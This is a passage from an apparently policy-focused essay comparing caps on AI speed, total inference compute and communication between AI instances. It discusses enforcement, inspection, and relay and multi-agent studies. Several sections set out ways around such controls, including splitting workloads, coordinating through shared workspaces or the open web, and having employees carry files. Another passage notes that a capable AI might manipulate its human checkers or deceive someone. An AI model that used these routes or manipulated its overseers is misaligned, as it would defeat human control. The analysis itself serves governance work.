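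Extra machines can greatly speed up some problems that are "inherently serial". Predicting one cell of Rule 110 after N rows takes about N² cell updates, but all the updates within a row can happen at once. If N is one million, a single processor needs about a trillion steps, while one or two million processors need about a million. The problem still counts as inherently serial because a million steps is far more than a polylogarithmic number, but an operator with a million copies would finish hundreds of thousands of times sooner than an operator with one. Repeated squaring is a much better example of a problem where a speed cap binds, because its total work is hardly greater than its depth.

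Much of research is search, which can often be divided among copies. For problems believed to lie outside P, such as finding a proof in the general case, Liu and colleagues accept that the number of possibilities may matter more than the number of steps that must happen in order. Worst-case theory has also been a poor guide to what AI can do with particular problems. Fortnow recalls in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that he once thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. Less than five years later, AI models find the proofs themselves, although nobody has found the efficient general method that P = NP would imply.

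Copies can also replace some sequential decisions with guesses. Suppose a line of reasoning passes through ten decisions, each with four plausible options, and only the final result reveals whether the choices were right. About a million copies (4^10 = 1,048,576) can try every combination at once, but twenty such decisions would require about a trillion copies. Liu and colleagues likewise note that many machines can guess and check whole simulated sequences of events, but that the expected number of guesses grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. Adding copies therefore shortens such a chain only slowly, unless the model can rule out most options in advance.

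A good guess in the middle of a problem can save much more time. If a mathematician suspects that a lemma is true, one group of instances can try to prove it while another assumes it and works on the main theorem. If the guess is correct and the two parts take equally long, the total time falls by half. Wrong guesses waste work, but this matters less when copies are cheap to run. The saving depends on recognizing a useful milestone before reaching it, which may be the hardest part of an unfamiliar problem.

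Checking a result often takes fewer sequential steps than finding it. A large group of machines with a complete record of a Rule 110 run can simultaneously check every cell against its neighbors in the previous row. They can also check in parallel the listed squarings in a time-lock puzzle, or the lines of a formal proof in which every line names the earlier lines it uses. Fast checking doesn't help the first group find a result, but it lets later groups verify the result and build on it without repeating the search.

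Approximation can remove the need for a long chain of dependent steps. Predicting the exact position of every molecule in a gas may require following a long series of collisions, but an engineer who needs only the pressure can use a short formula. Similarly, a planner may need only a plan that works, not the best possible one. Liu and colleagues constructed decision problems where approximation does not help, but they did not show how often real planning problems resemble them.

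An AI trying to persuade someone usually has to wait for each reply, and a million copies could talk with a million people at the same pace. Capping the AI at human speed would barely slow this, because the wait for replies already limits the pace. A cap would matter more against an automated opponent, where each side could respond as soon as it had worked out its next move.

### Waiting for experiments

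Those who expect serial steps to limit AI also argue that some waiting involves no thinking. Cells take time to divide, and engineers need time to build a new instrument. Copies can run many experiments at once if they have enough equipment, but they can't design an experiment around a result that doesn't exist yet. Yudkowsky gives the example of high-energy physics, where progress depends on expensive particle accelerators. He also expects that astronomers who thought twice as fast would mostly become more frustrated about telescope time.

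Such delays would slow a fast AI with or without a cap. The cap adds a significant delay only where the thinking between experiments takes a substantial share of the time. For example, a project might have 50 rounds, each consisting of a 100,000-token chain of reasoning followed by an experiment.

| Length of each experiment | Total time at 6 tokens per second | Total time at 750 tokens per second |
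|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 10 days | 10.2 hours |
| 1 day | 59.6 days | 50.1 days |
| 1 week | 359.6 days | 350.1 days |

The cap makes the project more than 20 times slower if each test is a ten-minute software run, but adds less than 3 percent to its duration if each is a week-long laboratory experiment. Copies could reduce even that delay by using the week to prepare a plan for each likely result. The cap would therefore slow mathematics and software most, since their tests are quick, and would have the least effect in fields where equipment already limits the pace.

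Yudkowsky doubts that equipment is the main constraint in most fields today. Many laboratories close at night so their researchers can sleep, which suggests that researchers' time is scarcer than instrument time. If AI removed that shortage, he expects investment would shift toward faster instruments, although building them would take much longer than rewriting an algorithm.

Better reasoning can also make some experiments unnecessary. In 2013 Yudkowsky suggested that an AI might predict protein structures by thought alone. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted many structures accurately enough to replace or shorten laboratory work that could take months. Predictions for different proteins do not depend on one another, so many copies of the program can work at the same time and give laboratories structures to start from, even if each copy runs slowly.

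## The view that total inference compute should be capped instead

Under a speed cap, an operator who wants more output can run more copies. A cap on the total rate of computation also limits how many copies can run, because every copy uses computation. Even with batching, the hardware has to do the arithmetic for each instance's tokens, so ten times as many instances running at the same speed use about ten times as much computation.

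Current rules do not cap total inference compute. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies only to the computation used to train a model, as did the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a US executive order that is no longer in force. Ansari considers the omission of inference compute a loophole, because a developer can make up for less training by having the model reason for longer or answer many times.

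### Aguirre's limit on connected systems

Aguirre's first proposal, in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future* (2023), was close to a speed cap: a limit of 10^16 FLOP per second on each neural network when it runs. He estimated that a model needs about 7 tokens per second to keep up with human thought. He also cited a leaked figure of 560 trillion operations per token for OpenAI's GPT-4. By that figure, the limit would hold GPT-4 to about 18 tokens per second.

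The leaked figure is almost certainly a thousand times too high. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) counts two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition, for each active parameter (each parameter the model uses for that token). At that rate, 560 trillion operations per token would imply 280 trillion active parameters. If the true figure was 560 billion, the same limit would allow nearly 18,000 tokens per second, enough for about 3,000 instances at human speed.

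Aguirre also conceded that a limit on each network might not be enough, since many networks connected in the right way could be superhuman together. His 2025 proposal in Keep the Future Human therefore limits a whole AI system, including all its connected networks and other software, to 10^20 FLOP per second. That is 10,000 times the earlier limit for each network.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* explain how to count compute. The count starts from an output, such as an answer or a piece of code, and includes every digital computation that could have changed it, even in doubtful cases. It extends back through the outputs of other models and through training, and stops only where a person has significantly changed the input. The total is the Output Compute. The ceiling limits the Inference Compute Rate, which is the increase in Output Compute from one output to the next, divided by the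 time between them.

Under this rule, networks count as one system if they pass information to one another. If a thousand instances send their findings to a coordinator, all their computation counts toward the coordinator's report, whoever owns the chips. Instances that answer unrelated customers remain separate, even if they run in the same batch. For a single network running steadily, Aguirre suggests using the total speed of the cluster as an approximation. That is much easier to measure, but it would count the instances serving unrelated customers as one system.

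The strict rule also has odd results. The count for an instance that reads a web page written by another company's AI includes all the computation behind the page, unless a person has significantly edited the page. If a program picks the best of a thousand attempts, all thousand count, because any of them could have changed the result. But Aguirre leaves out trial models that a person has discarded. If the same exemption applied to answers, a company could have an employee pick the best attempt and count only that one.

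In addition to its rate limit of 10^20 FLOP per second, Keep the Future Human proposes that no output take more than 10^27 FLOP to produce, including the training of the model. A system running at the full rate would use that up in 10 million seconds, or about 116 days, even if training had used none of it. If training had used nine tenths of the allowance, fewer than 12 days would remain. The proposal therefore limits both how fast a connected team can work and how much it can do before a person has to step in.

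### How Aguirre would enforce it

Enforcement would begin with hardware, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. Companies would first send a regulator quarterly estimates for any model running at more than 10^18 FLOP per second, one percent of the ceiling. Aguirre puts that at about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 100 of its newer B200 chips, which would cost about $5 million. At that rate, a system at the ceiling would need about 10,000 B200s, costing about $500 million.

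Closely connected clusters above the reporting level would also need regular permission from a remote "governor", which would receive data on their use and could refuse further computation. Later, an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency would receive the data directly. Member countries would restrict exports of high-end chips to countries that stayed out. The agency could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved, or raise it if developers found ways to guarantee safety.

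### How many instances fit under the ceiling

Suppose a model has 10^12 active parameters. This is an assumption, since the leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models. At two operations per parameter, each output token costs about 2 × 10^12 operations. This leaves out attention, the part of the calculation that relates a token to earlier ones. A ceiling of 10^20 FLOP per second then allows

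10^20 / (2 × 10^12) = 50 million tokens per second

| Speed of each instance | Number of instances | Time for one instance to write 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens per second | 8.3 million | 4.6 hours |
| 60 tokens per second | 833,000 | 28 minutes |
| 600 tokens per second | 83,000 | 2.8 minutes |

All three rows use the same amount of computation, so a compute cap does not limit which one an operator chooses. An operator could run fewer, faster instances for a long chain of dependent steps, then switch to millions of slow ones for work that divides well. If the regulator counted the capacity of the chips, the operator could run somewhat fewer fast instances than the table shows, because very fast serving uses hardware less efficiently.

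A regulator could impose both caps. Adding a speed cap of 6 tokens per second would keep the operator in the first row. That would prevent the 100-fold gain in speed but still permit 8.3 million copies, more than the 7 million digital workers that Denain, Ho and Sevilla estimated OpenAI's hardware could support.

Keeping the population small would require a much lower ceiling. A thousand instances of this model at human speed use 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP per second, close to Aguirre's original limit. But by his figures, that is the combined rated speed of about a dozen H100 chips, so inspectors would have to supervise individual servers instead of large data centers.

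Unlike a cap on output tokens, a compute cap also limits reading. An instance that reads eight new tokens for every one it writes uses about nine times as much computation as the table assumes, so only about 930,000 such instances could run at human speed. Copies that read one another's reports would use part of the team's compute allowance to do so.

### Capping the computation spent on research

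A narrower proposal covers only the compute that AI companies use for their own research. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof recommends a hard cap on how much each company may use for research and development in a year. Below the cap, companies would pay a tax that rose with use, although small companies would be exempt. A separate limit on single training runs would keep a company from using its whole allowance on one large model. Companies could earn a higher cap by showing they could manage faster progress safely.

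felipecalerof's cap would limit copies used for research, where many people worry about them most. It would count any computation that a company controls and that benefits its research, so a million AI researchers would use up the allowance even if each one thought slowly. The cap would not limit copies that serve customers.

The case for targeting research rests partly on an estimate that final training runs use only about a tenth of a company's research compute. felipecalerof thinks most algorithmic improvements come from the rest, but notes that the estimate covers one company in one year, with some supporting evidence from smaller Chinese companies. The proposal combines a cap, which suits dangers that may appear abruptly, such as loss of control over an AI, with a tax, which suits gradual disruption and gives the most valuable projects a way to continue.

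felipecalerof finds other ways of slowing AI less suitable:

- A flat tax on tokens would fall on all use of AI, although the risk of catastrophe comes mainly from more capable models.
- A ban on new data centers would also hit useful specialized systems such as AlphaFold.
- A six-month pause in training would let better chips and algorithms accumulate, so capabilities would jump when it ended. The pause might then add no time in the later period when safety work would be most useful.

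The last objection also applies to a cap that stays in place for years. As the gap widens between what companies are allowed to do and what they could do, the rules become more tempting to break, and more organizations become able to break them. felipecalerof would let the cap rise gradually to relieve some of this pressure.

In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, suggests that companies use at least 70 percent of their computation to serve outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose results they publish. That leaves 5 percent for making models more capable, but this 5 percent grows in absolute terms as a company adds hardware. If OpenAI's chips could support 7 million digital workers, 5 percent of them would still support 350,000. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that most of the extra time gained by a fixed share comes at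 lower levels of capability, when a slowdown is less valuable.

### Better algorithms

A fixed ceiling becomes looser as algorithms improve. Keep the Future Human cites a finding that the computation needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If language models improved at that rate, 10^20 FLOP per second would do almost 100 times as much useful work after five years. To keep the original effect, the agency would have to lower the ceiling to about 10^18, the level at which Aguirre's plan would require companies to start reporting. Aguirre accepts that a compute cap might eventually become largely irrelevant and sees it as a way to gain time.

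A speed cap also becomes less restrictive when models need fewer tokens to reach a conclusion. But if engineers reduce the compute each token takes without changing how many tokens the model needs, a speed cap still limits each instance to the same speed, while a compute cap lets the operator run more instances or run them faster.

Limiting research computation addresses the cause of the erosion by slowing the search for better algorithms, but it can't stop the search altogether. Companies also learn from published work and from one another, and the AI Futures Project expects human engineers to keep finding more efficient ways to run models even if companies had to use all their chips to serve customers.

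### Harmless use

The effect on harmless use depends on how the regulator defines a system. Epoch AI reports that Google processes about 1.2 billion tokens per second across its services, probably counting both input and output. Processing them with the worked example's trillion-parameter model would take 2.4 × 10^21 FLOP per second, 24 times Aguirre's ceiling. Google's actual models may be much smaller, but if a system includes everything a company runs, the cap could still interfere with ordinary searches and translations.

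Aguirre's causal rule largely avoids this, because one person's search doesn't affect another's. The rule would still stop a medical research team that needed more than 10^20 FLOP per second for a single connected project. felipecalerof's cap wouldn't restrict outside customers, but it would restrict harmless research inside AI companies along with dangerous research. Neither a compute cap nor a speed cap can distinguish a search for a drug from a search for a weapon.

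### Splitting one workload into many

An owner could divide a large project into several systems, each just below the ceiling. Using separate companies and accounts would not avoid the cap under the causal rule if the instances exchanged results, but a regulator would have to discover the exchange. felipecalerof concedes that caps on individual companies encourage this kind of splitting and says the rules would need to count related companies' compute use together. A company could also label research as customer use. Subtracting customer use from the total capacity of the company's chips gives a rough check, but not if the company has falsified the customer figure.

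The exemption for human changes offers a way to split a project openly. Ten systems could each run at the ceiling while ten employees rewrote each system's daily findings for the next. Whether this was legal would depend on how much rewriting counted as significant. The project would at least have to wait for people, who would see what passed between the systems.

Some hardware barriers would do little to prevent splitting because they are designed to limit training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes groups of 128 chips with fast internal connections but very slow links to the outside. These links would be too slow for the large updates that chips exchange during training but fast enough for text, so instances in different groups could still send each other reports.

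### What an inspector would have to measure

To verify a compute cap, an inspector would first count chips and estimate how much computation they had done. In one procedure from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a data center keeps a register of its chips' activities. The inspector reruns some of the declared work on trusted hardware, then checks that the unaccounted-for chip-hours are too few for anything forbidden. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes using sensors outside the chips to estimate total use, so that inspectors can compare it with the declared amount. Under Aguirre's rule, inspectors would also need to know which instances had exchanged information. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device that would capture a cluster's network traffic for later verification, which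 could help trace these exchanges.

Counting chips gives only a rough idea of how many instances they can run. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips is rated at 7.2 × 10^17 operations per second in low-precision arithmetic, so about 139 racks would reach 10^20. Epoch AI estimates that one rack running Kimi K2.6 produces about 400,000 output tokens per second when each request has 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At that rate, the 139 racks could support about 9 million instances at human speed. But Epoch AI's estimates for the newest Nvidia chips fall by a factor of 40 when the input is 128,000 tokens long. With the same drop, the 139 racks would support about 230,000 instances.

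The difference arises largely because the chips have to fetch an instance's stored context from memory for each new token, and rated FLOP per second doesn't measure how fast they can do that. Specialized chips make comparison harder still, because some keep the model in memory on the chip itself and can run it much faster than a conventional chip with the same rating. Ratings also depend on numerical precision, and Aguirre recommends counting in 16-bit operations and agreeing on conversion factors for other formats. Regulators could also test each type of hardware on a standard set of models and workloads, although they would need to repeat the tests as chips and software changed.

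None of these totals would reveal a breach of a speed cap. An inspector who knew that a data center produced 50 million tokens per second could not tell whether it was running 8.3 million instances at 6 tokens per second or 83,000 at 600. The inspector would also need trustworthy records of when each instance produced each token, including reasoning that never left the data center. Even those records could be misleading, because in speculative decoding, a common technique, a small model drafts several tokens and the main model checks them in a single pass, so the number of tokens per second exceeds the number of passes.

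An operator can also change instances' speed in software within moments, but installing thousands of extra chips takes longer and leaves physical evidence. A speed cap would therefore need continuous monitoring inside the data center. Inspectors could check a limit on total capacity partly from outside, though Aguirre's limit on each connected system would still require them to trace communication.

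Both kinds of inspection depend heavily on the operator's cooperation. Ansari reviewed 20 ways to monitor, verify or control AI while it runs and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial use. He rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the AI itself.

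## The view that communication between instances should be limited

A communication limit would let operators run as many copies of an AI as they like but restrict what the copies can pass to one another, whereas a compute cap keeps the number of copies small. Supporters argue that a million copies that exchange nothing are only a million individuals working at human speed, since none can build on what another has found. In their view, the copies become something like Bostrom's collective superintelligence only when they share results.

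*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) argues that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is generally intelligent alone. Its example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs calculations on them, and a coordinator writes up the result. No single agent could produce the report, so the four have to communicate to produce it.

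The example fits copies of one model less well, because copies start with the same skills. But they can hold different documents and use different tools, and each can fit only so much text in its context, so they also gain from pooling their work. Tomašev and colleagues also see an advantage for control, because messages travel through an external system where people can record, delay or block them, while developers find it hard to follow what happens inside a model.

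### What a limit could cover

| What the limit restricts | Example of a rule | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | At most 400 characters per message | Handing over a full context, a long log or a large file |
| Frequency | One exchange per day | Quick back-and-forth, such as a debate |
| Partners | Groups of ten, with no links between groups | Spreading a discovery through the whole population |
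| Shared files and memory | A private workspace for each instance, erased when it stops | Building up a common stock of results |
| Reuse of output | No instance may read another's output until a person approves it | Continuing a line of reasoning from one instance to the next |

Tomašev and colleagues would combine several of these. In their plan, an agent in a group that runs code could reach one in a group with access to data only through a slow, monitored gateway. Operators could charge a small tax on each interaction, and automatic monitors could limit the rate of interaction if activity suddenly rose. In an emergency, the operators could slow all interaction between agents. The plan concerns a managed market of agents with different owners, and its rate limits mostly take effect after a warning sign. A permanent limit to accompany a speed cap would have to be stricter.

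It would also have to treat forking as communication, since each new copy receives the original's entire context.

### What messages make possible

In *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025) use a simplified model to work out what a team of language models gains from exchanging messages. They divide an input of N items equally among w agents. At each step, an agent either writes a reasoning token or sends a single token to one or all of the others. They track the total number of steps, the number of messages and the serial depth. Dividing a task can save time, but it cannot reduce the total number of steps by more than a constant factor, because a single agent could do all the agents' work in turn.

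Suppose 1,000 instances each hold 1,000 different facts about people. When asked who Maria's neighbor is, all the instances check their own facts at the same time, and the one that finds the answer reports it. This takes one message, however many instances there are.

Suppose the question is who employs the friend of Maria's neighbor. One instance has the fact that the neighbor is Tom, another that Tom's friend is Ana, and a third that Ana works for Lee. The second instance may hold hundreds of facts about friends, and it can't identify the relevant one until it receives Tom's name. The third has to wait for Ana's name. In the worst case, the number of rounds and the number of messages are both proportional to the number of links in the question. Extra instances don't shorten this chain, and they add to the total work because each one searches its facts again at every link.

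Other tasks benefit greatly from messages between instances. One example is working out whether a light is on after a list of a million entries, each of which either flips the switch or leaves it alone. One instance that writes a token per entry at 6 tokens per second needs 46 hours. If 1,000 instances take 1,000 entries each, they finish their parts in less than three minutes, and each reports only whether its part changes the light overall. The instances can then combine the reports in pairs over ten short rounds.

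Leaving out constant factors, the results are:

| Task | Serial depth | Messages | Effect of adding instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one item among N | Constant | Constant | Room for more input, but no gain in speed |
| Track a state through N changes | N/w + log w | w | Almost w times faster, until log w becomes significant |
| Follow k references | k | k | Room for more input, but no gain in speed |

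Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also prove that a team can't save much time with a fixed number of messages. If a fixed number is enough for any input length and any number of agents, a single agent could do the task in a fixed number of steps. Voting can't replace messages either. If each instance sees the whole list of switch flips, thinks for about log N steps and votes without consulting the others, the number of voters needed grows exponentially with some power of N. If the instances share partial results, N of them are enough to finish in about the same time.

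Experiments with two of Meta's Llama 3 models broadly matched the theory. On the switch problem, combining partial results worked better than voting, especially for long lists. On chains of references, passing each answer along usually beat voting, by a wider margin on longer chains, though voting sometimes did better on the shortest ones. With heavy communication, the models kept repeating the question and explaining the procedure to one another, an overhead not included in the theory.

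These results support the view that links between instances matter, but they also show that a link can help while carrying very little information. In the switch problem, about a thousand one-bit messages make the team almost a thousand times faster than one instance, and no plausible limit on volume would prevent that. The speedup depends on each instance being able to summarize its part without knowing whether the light was on when that part began. Many arguments can't be summarized this way, because the meaning of a later step depends on what earlier steps established.

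### Fewer exchanges or smaller messages

A limit on how often instances communicate slows one of the two kinds of task far more than the other. If instances may exchange messages only once an hour, following a chain of 100 references scattered among them takes more than four days. The limit hardly affects the switch problem, because all 1,000 instances can report to one coordinator in a single exchange, and the coordinator needs only three more minutes to combine the reports.

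Instances can also make up for fewer exchanges by sending more each time. Theorists study this tradeoff with a problem called pointer chasing. Alice and Bob each hold a table of n entries, and each entry refers to one in the other's table. They have to follow k references from a given entry. *Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (2025) credits Papadimitriou and Sipser with introducing the problem and showing that, for two references, one round of communication takes exponentially more bits than two rounds.

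For longer chains, *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination* (Mao, Yang and Zhang, 2024) compares the communication needed with k rounds and with k − 1. With k rounds, the two sides take turns sending the next reference, which takes about k·log n bits in total. With k − 1 rounds, the paper proves that they need at least on the order of n/k + k bits, even if they can be wrong a third of the time. For tables of a million entries and a chain of ten references, that is about 200 bits with ten rounds and, ignoring constant factors, at least about 100,000 with nine.

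The extra data is substantial, but computers can easily handle it. Alice could send Bob her whole table, which at 20 bits per entry comes to 2.5 megabytes, and he could then follow the chain to the end without asking her anything. A limit on frequency therefore needs a limit on volume as well, because otherwise instances could swap large files once a day and work independently in between.

### Passing a line of reasoning to a fresh instance

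A depth cap, which resets an instance after a set number of steps, can break a long line of thought only if the successor receives too little to continue it. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) trained a small reasoning model to work under such resets. They wanted to save computation, since each token takes more computation to produce as the context grows. When the model filled a context of 8,000 tokens, the system erased everything except the question, about the first hundred tokens of reasoning and the last 4,000. The model then wrote up to 4,000 more tokens before the next reset. Four resets allowed 24,000 tokens of thought.

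On competition mathematics, this model matched or beat one trained to think in an unbroken chain of 24,000 tokens. When the researchers allowed longer reasoning, it kept improving after the other leveled off. It solved some problems only after as many as 140,000 tokens, which takes about 34 successive contexts. A cap of 8,000 steps per instance would not have prevented this. A speed cap would still have slowed it, because 140,000 tokens take six and a half hours at 6 tokens per second, whether one instance writes them all or 34 write them in turn.

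With a smaller carryover of 1,000 tokens and contexts of 2,000, the model was less accurate throughout, although training still raised its accuracy above the starting level. Aghajohari and colleagues also tested larger models without special training and found a weakness on crosswords, where a reset can erase words the model has already found. A depth cap therefore works best on tasks that require remembering a lot. To enforce the cap on other tasks, a regulator would have to allow much less than 1,000 tokens per handover or ban handovers completely.

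### Ought's relay experiments

The research organization Ought tested whether people could solve a hard problem through many small contributions, with each person handing the work over to the next. *solving math problems by relay* describes an experiment from late 2018, in which 103 volunteer programmers attempted 40 puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming problems. Each programmer had ten minutes with a shared document and code editor before a new one took over. A programmer working alone would have needed an estimated 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. After 48 hours of work, the programmers had solved four of the 40 puzzles.

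The notes often failed to convey an understanding of the problem. One player recalled opening a ten-page document that listed everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and sometimes spent the whole ten-minute turn reading. This player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, that didn't require understanding the whole puzzle. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a one-line bug survived to the end because it was hard to find in such a large program in ten minutes.

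The handovers hurt performance less than the low success rate suggests. The relays spent an average of 72 minutes on each puzzle, which might not have been enough for one person either, and 15 of the 40 puzzles had at most five turns. Players varied in skill, few had much practice at relays, and Ought did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. AI instances would also lose less time to reading, because a cap on output does not slow reading.

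Ought also had people answer reading questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, by splitting them into subquestions for others to answer. Ought's *progress update* (2018) reports that questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way. In most sessions, each contribution had a time limit of about 90 seconds, which made people frantic. Ought came to prefer limiting how much a contributor could read and write, for example to 400 characters each. That is roughly 100 tokens, a tenth of the smallest carryover that Aghajohari and colleagues tested. Ought was confident that its participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

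In the thought experiment behind this research, from Ought's *Factored Cognition*, a person has 15 minutes to answer a question and can delegate 100 tasks to copies, each of which has 15 minutes and 100 helpers of its own. The copies are so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If they instead worked at human speed, with three levels of helpers (about a million in all), the helpers would add 45 minutes if everyone delegated all 100 tasks at once. If each task depended on the answer to the one before, the whole process would take almost 29 years. A speed cap can therefore severely limit a large organization of copies that communicate freely, if their tasks depend on one another.

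### Ways around a communication limit

Some work needs almost no communication. Many instances can attempt the same proof separately while a program checks each attempt, and only the successful instance has to report. Searching for security flaws, or for one fact among a million, works the same way. A communication limit would barely affect these uses of copies. The next section discusses how far separate attempts can replace a longer line of thought.

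Instances that share a workspace can communicate through it without messaging one another directly. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes how 16 instances of Anthropic's Claude wrote a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a processor can run. They had no coordinator and sent one another no direct messages, so a ban on such messages would have changed nothing. Each instance worked on its own copy of the code, sent its changes to a shared repository, and claimed tasks by placing small text files there. Because every new session began with no memory of the previous ones, Carlini instructed the instances to keep progress notes in the repository. After nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks, they had written 100,000 lines of code that could compile the Linux operating system.

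Banning notes as well would slow such a team but might not stop it. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had other agents take over. Some got only the half-finished files, and others also got notes or a full log. The notes and logs reduced the median number of actions and tool responses by 20 to 59 percent, depending on the model and the format. The gains in success were smaller. Among tasks still unfinished at the handover, successors with only the files completed 14 to 24 percent, compared with 24 to 28 percent for the best alternative. The files evidently contained much of what a successor needed, and working out the rest took extra steps. Under a speed cap, those steps would take longer.

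To close this channel, a regulator would have to give each instance a separate workspace, which would also prevent much ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) points out that instances editing the same code need to avoid interfering with one another, and that they do better when they can share what they have learned. It expects AI companies to train models to coordinate instead of relying on fixed instructions. A strict limit would therefore cost companies a lot of money, while their models would become better at using whatever communication it still allowed. But Epoch AI also thinks most economically valuable tasks divide into parts that need only occasional sharing. If so, a moderate limit would harm business less, but it would also do less to restrain a project that people had reason to fear.

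Tomašev and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as a leakage problem. The agents are useful because they can affect the world outside their enclosure, but every channel that lets them do so is also a possible way out. For example, two isolated groups that can both publish and read web pages can exchange results through the open internet. Tomašev and colleagues would route outside data through approved gateways and have people check consequential outputs. They also note that automated agents can learn to coordinate without communicating directly.

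An employee can also restore the link by copying a file from one group of instances to another, even without understanding the file. Tomašev and colleagues expect that people may become part of a network of agents, doing narrow jobs while the agents set the goals. A person may carry files only a few times a day, but as pointer chasing shows, large transfers can make up for low frequency.

A rule could require the employee to read and approve everything that passes between groups. At 6 tokens per second, reading a carryover of 4,000 tokens takes 11 minutes, so one person could approve about 43 in an eight-hour day. This would significantly limit a single long chain of reasoning, but checking a million instances would require an enormous staff. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that a capable system might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking.

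## Can many separate attempts replace one longer line of thought?

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same problem, have them work separately and choose one answer at the end. If enough separate attempts can match one longer line of thought, an operator under a speed cap can make up for slow instances by running more of them. If they can't, the cap still limits an operator who runs millions of copies only in isolation. The two views predict different results, and researchers have tested these predictions on particular tasks.

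The operator can choose the answer in two main ways. In a majority vote, the operator takes the answer that the most instances reached. This requires no knowledge of the subject, but the answers have to be easy to compare, so it works better for numbers than for essays, which are usually hard to compare. In best-of-N, the operator uses a checker to pick the best of N attempts. The checker might be a set of tests for a computer program, software that verifies formal proofs, a person, or another AI model.

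### The chance of at least one success

Suppose that each attempt solves a problem with probability p and that the attempts are independent. All N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

| Chance per attempt, p | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1,000,000 attempts | Attempts needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 65% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% | 44 |
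| 0.001 | 1% | 63% | over 99.99% | 4,603 |
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | No number is enough |

Running more copies can turn a rare success into a near certainty, but it can't help with a problem that no attempt would ever solve. The value of p also depends on how long each attempt may last. If a proof takes at least 50,000 tokens to work out and every instance has to stop after 20,000, then p is zero, apart from lucky guesses. Giving each instance more time would raise p, which increasing N can't do.

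The formula applies to one problem at a time. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that using a benchmark's average success rate for p overstates the gain. Suppose p is 0.2 for half the problems in a test and zero for the rest. The average is 0.1, so the formula would predict that 100 attempts solve nearly every problem, but they would solve only half.

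### Finding the right answer among many

The formula also assumes that somebody can recognize a correct answer. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, measured how much this matters. Five low-cost models, including DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5, each wrote three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. Of the 500 sets of programs, 457 contained at least one correct program. When the models judged their own programs, they submitted a correct one for 376 of the sets. Picking the program that passed the most example tests supplied with the task yielded a correct one for 453.

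The judge failed mainly because it often returned no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those cases raised the total from 376 to 437. In mathematics, where there were no tests to run, voting produced 182 correct answers from 292 sets and judging 186, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One model, Qwen3-Next, had a correct answer among its three on 38 of 60 problems but submitted a correct one on only 30.

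A vote fails when a wrong answer is more popular than the right one. If 30 percent of attempts reach the correct answer and 40 percent make the same mistake, adding attempts makes the mistake more likely to win. In *Model Capability Dominates*, Nitarach (2026) entered the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a contest of 50 olympiad-level problems, with five hours on a single chip. Voting among eight attempts solved an average of 39.3 problems over 21 runs, and 42 in the best run. According to the organizers, 20 attempts by this model include a correct answer on about 45.5 problems, and 100 attempts on about 49. Nitarach attributes the gap between 42 and 45.5 to voting, but some of it must come from comparing eight attempts with 20.

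Correlated errors make such mistakes common. On a multiple-choice test reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but this is weak evidence that the group knew the answers, because 15 random guessers would do as well if each question had four options. Using different models doesn't fully solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

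Nitarach found no positive correlation among attempts at the same problem. But its formula for estimating correlation always gives −1/(N − 1), regardless of the votes, so this result can't show whether the errors were correlated.

Checkers make correlated errors too. The nine judges in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) came from seven model families but gave only about as much information as two independent judges. Repeated ratings from one model gave even less in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), where ten ratings carried as much information as 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones, depending on the model. An operator with a million copies and no outside test therefore can't get a reliable checker just by assigning more copies to the job.

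Separate attempts also require a task that can be restarted. In some of Yang and colleagues' tasks, a model operated apps, and each action could change the data that later actions relied on. The model could compare several plans in advance but carry out only one. Similarly, an AI trying to deceive a particular person may get only one try, however many copies are available.

### Step limits and deadlines

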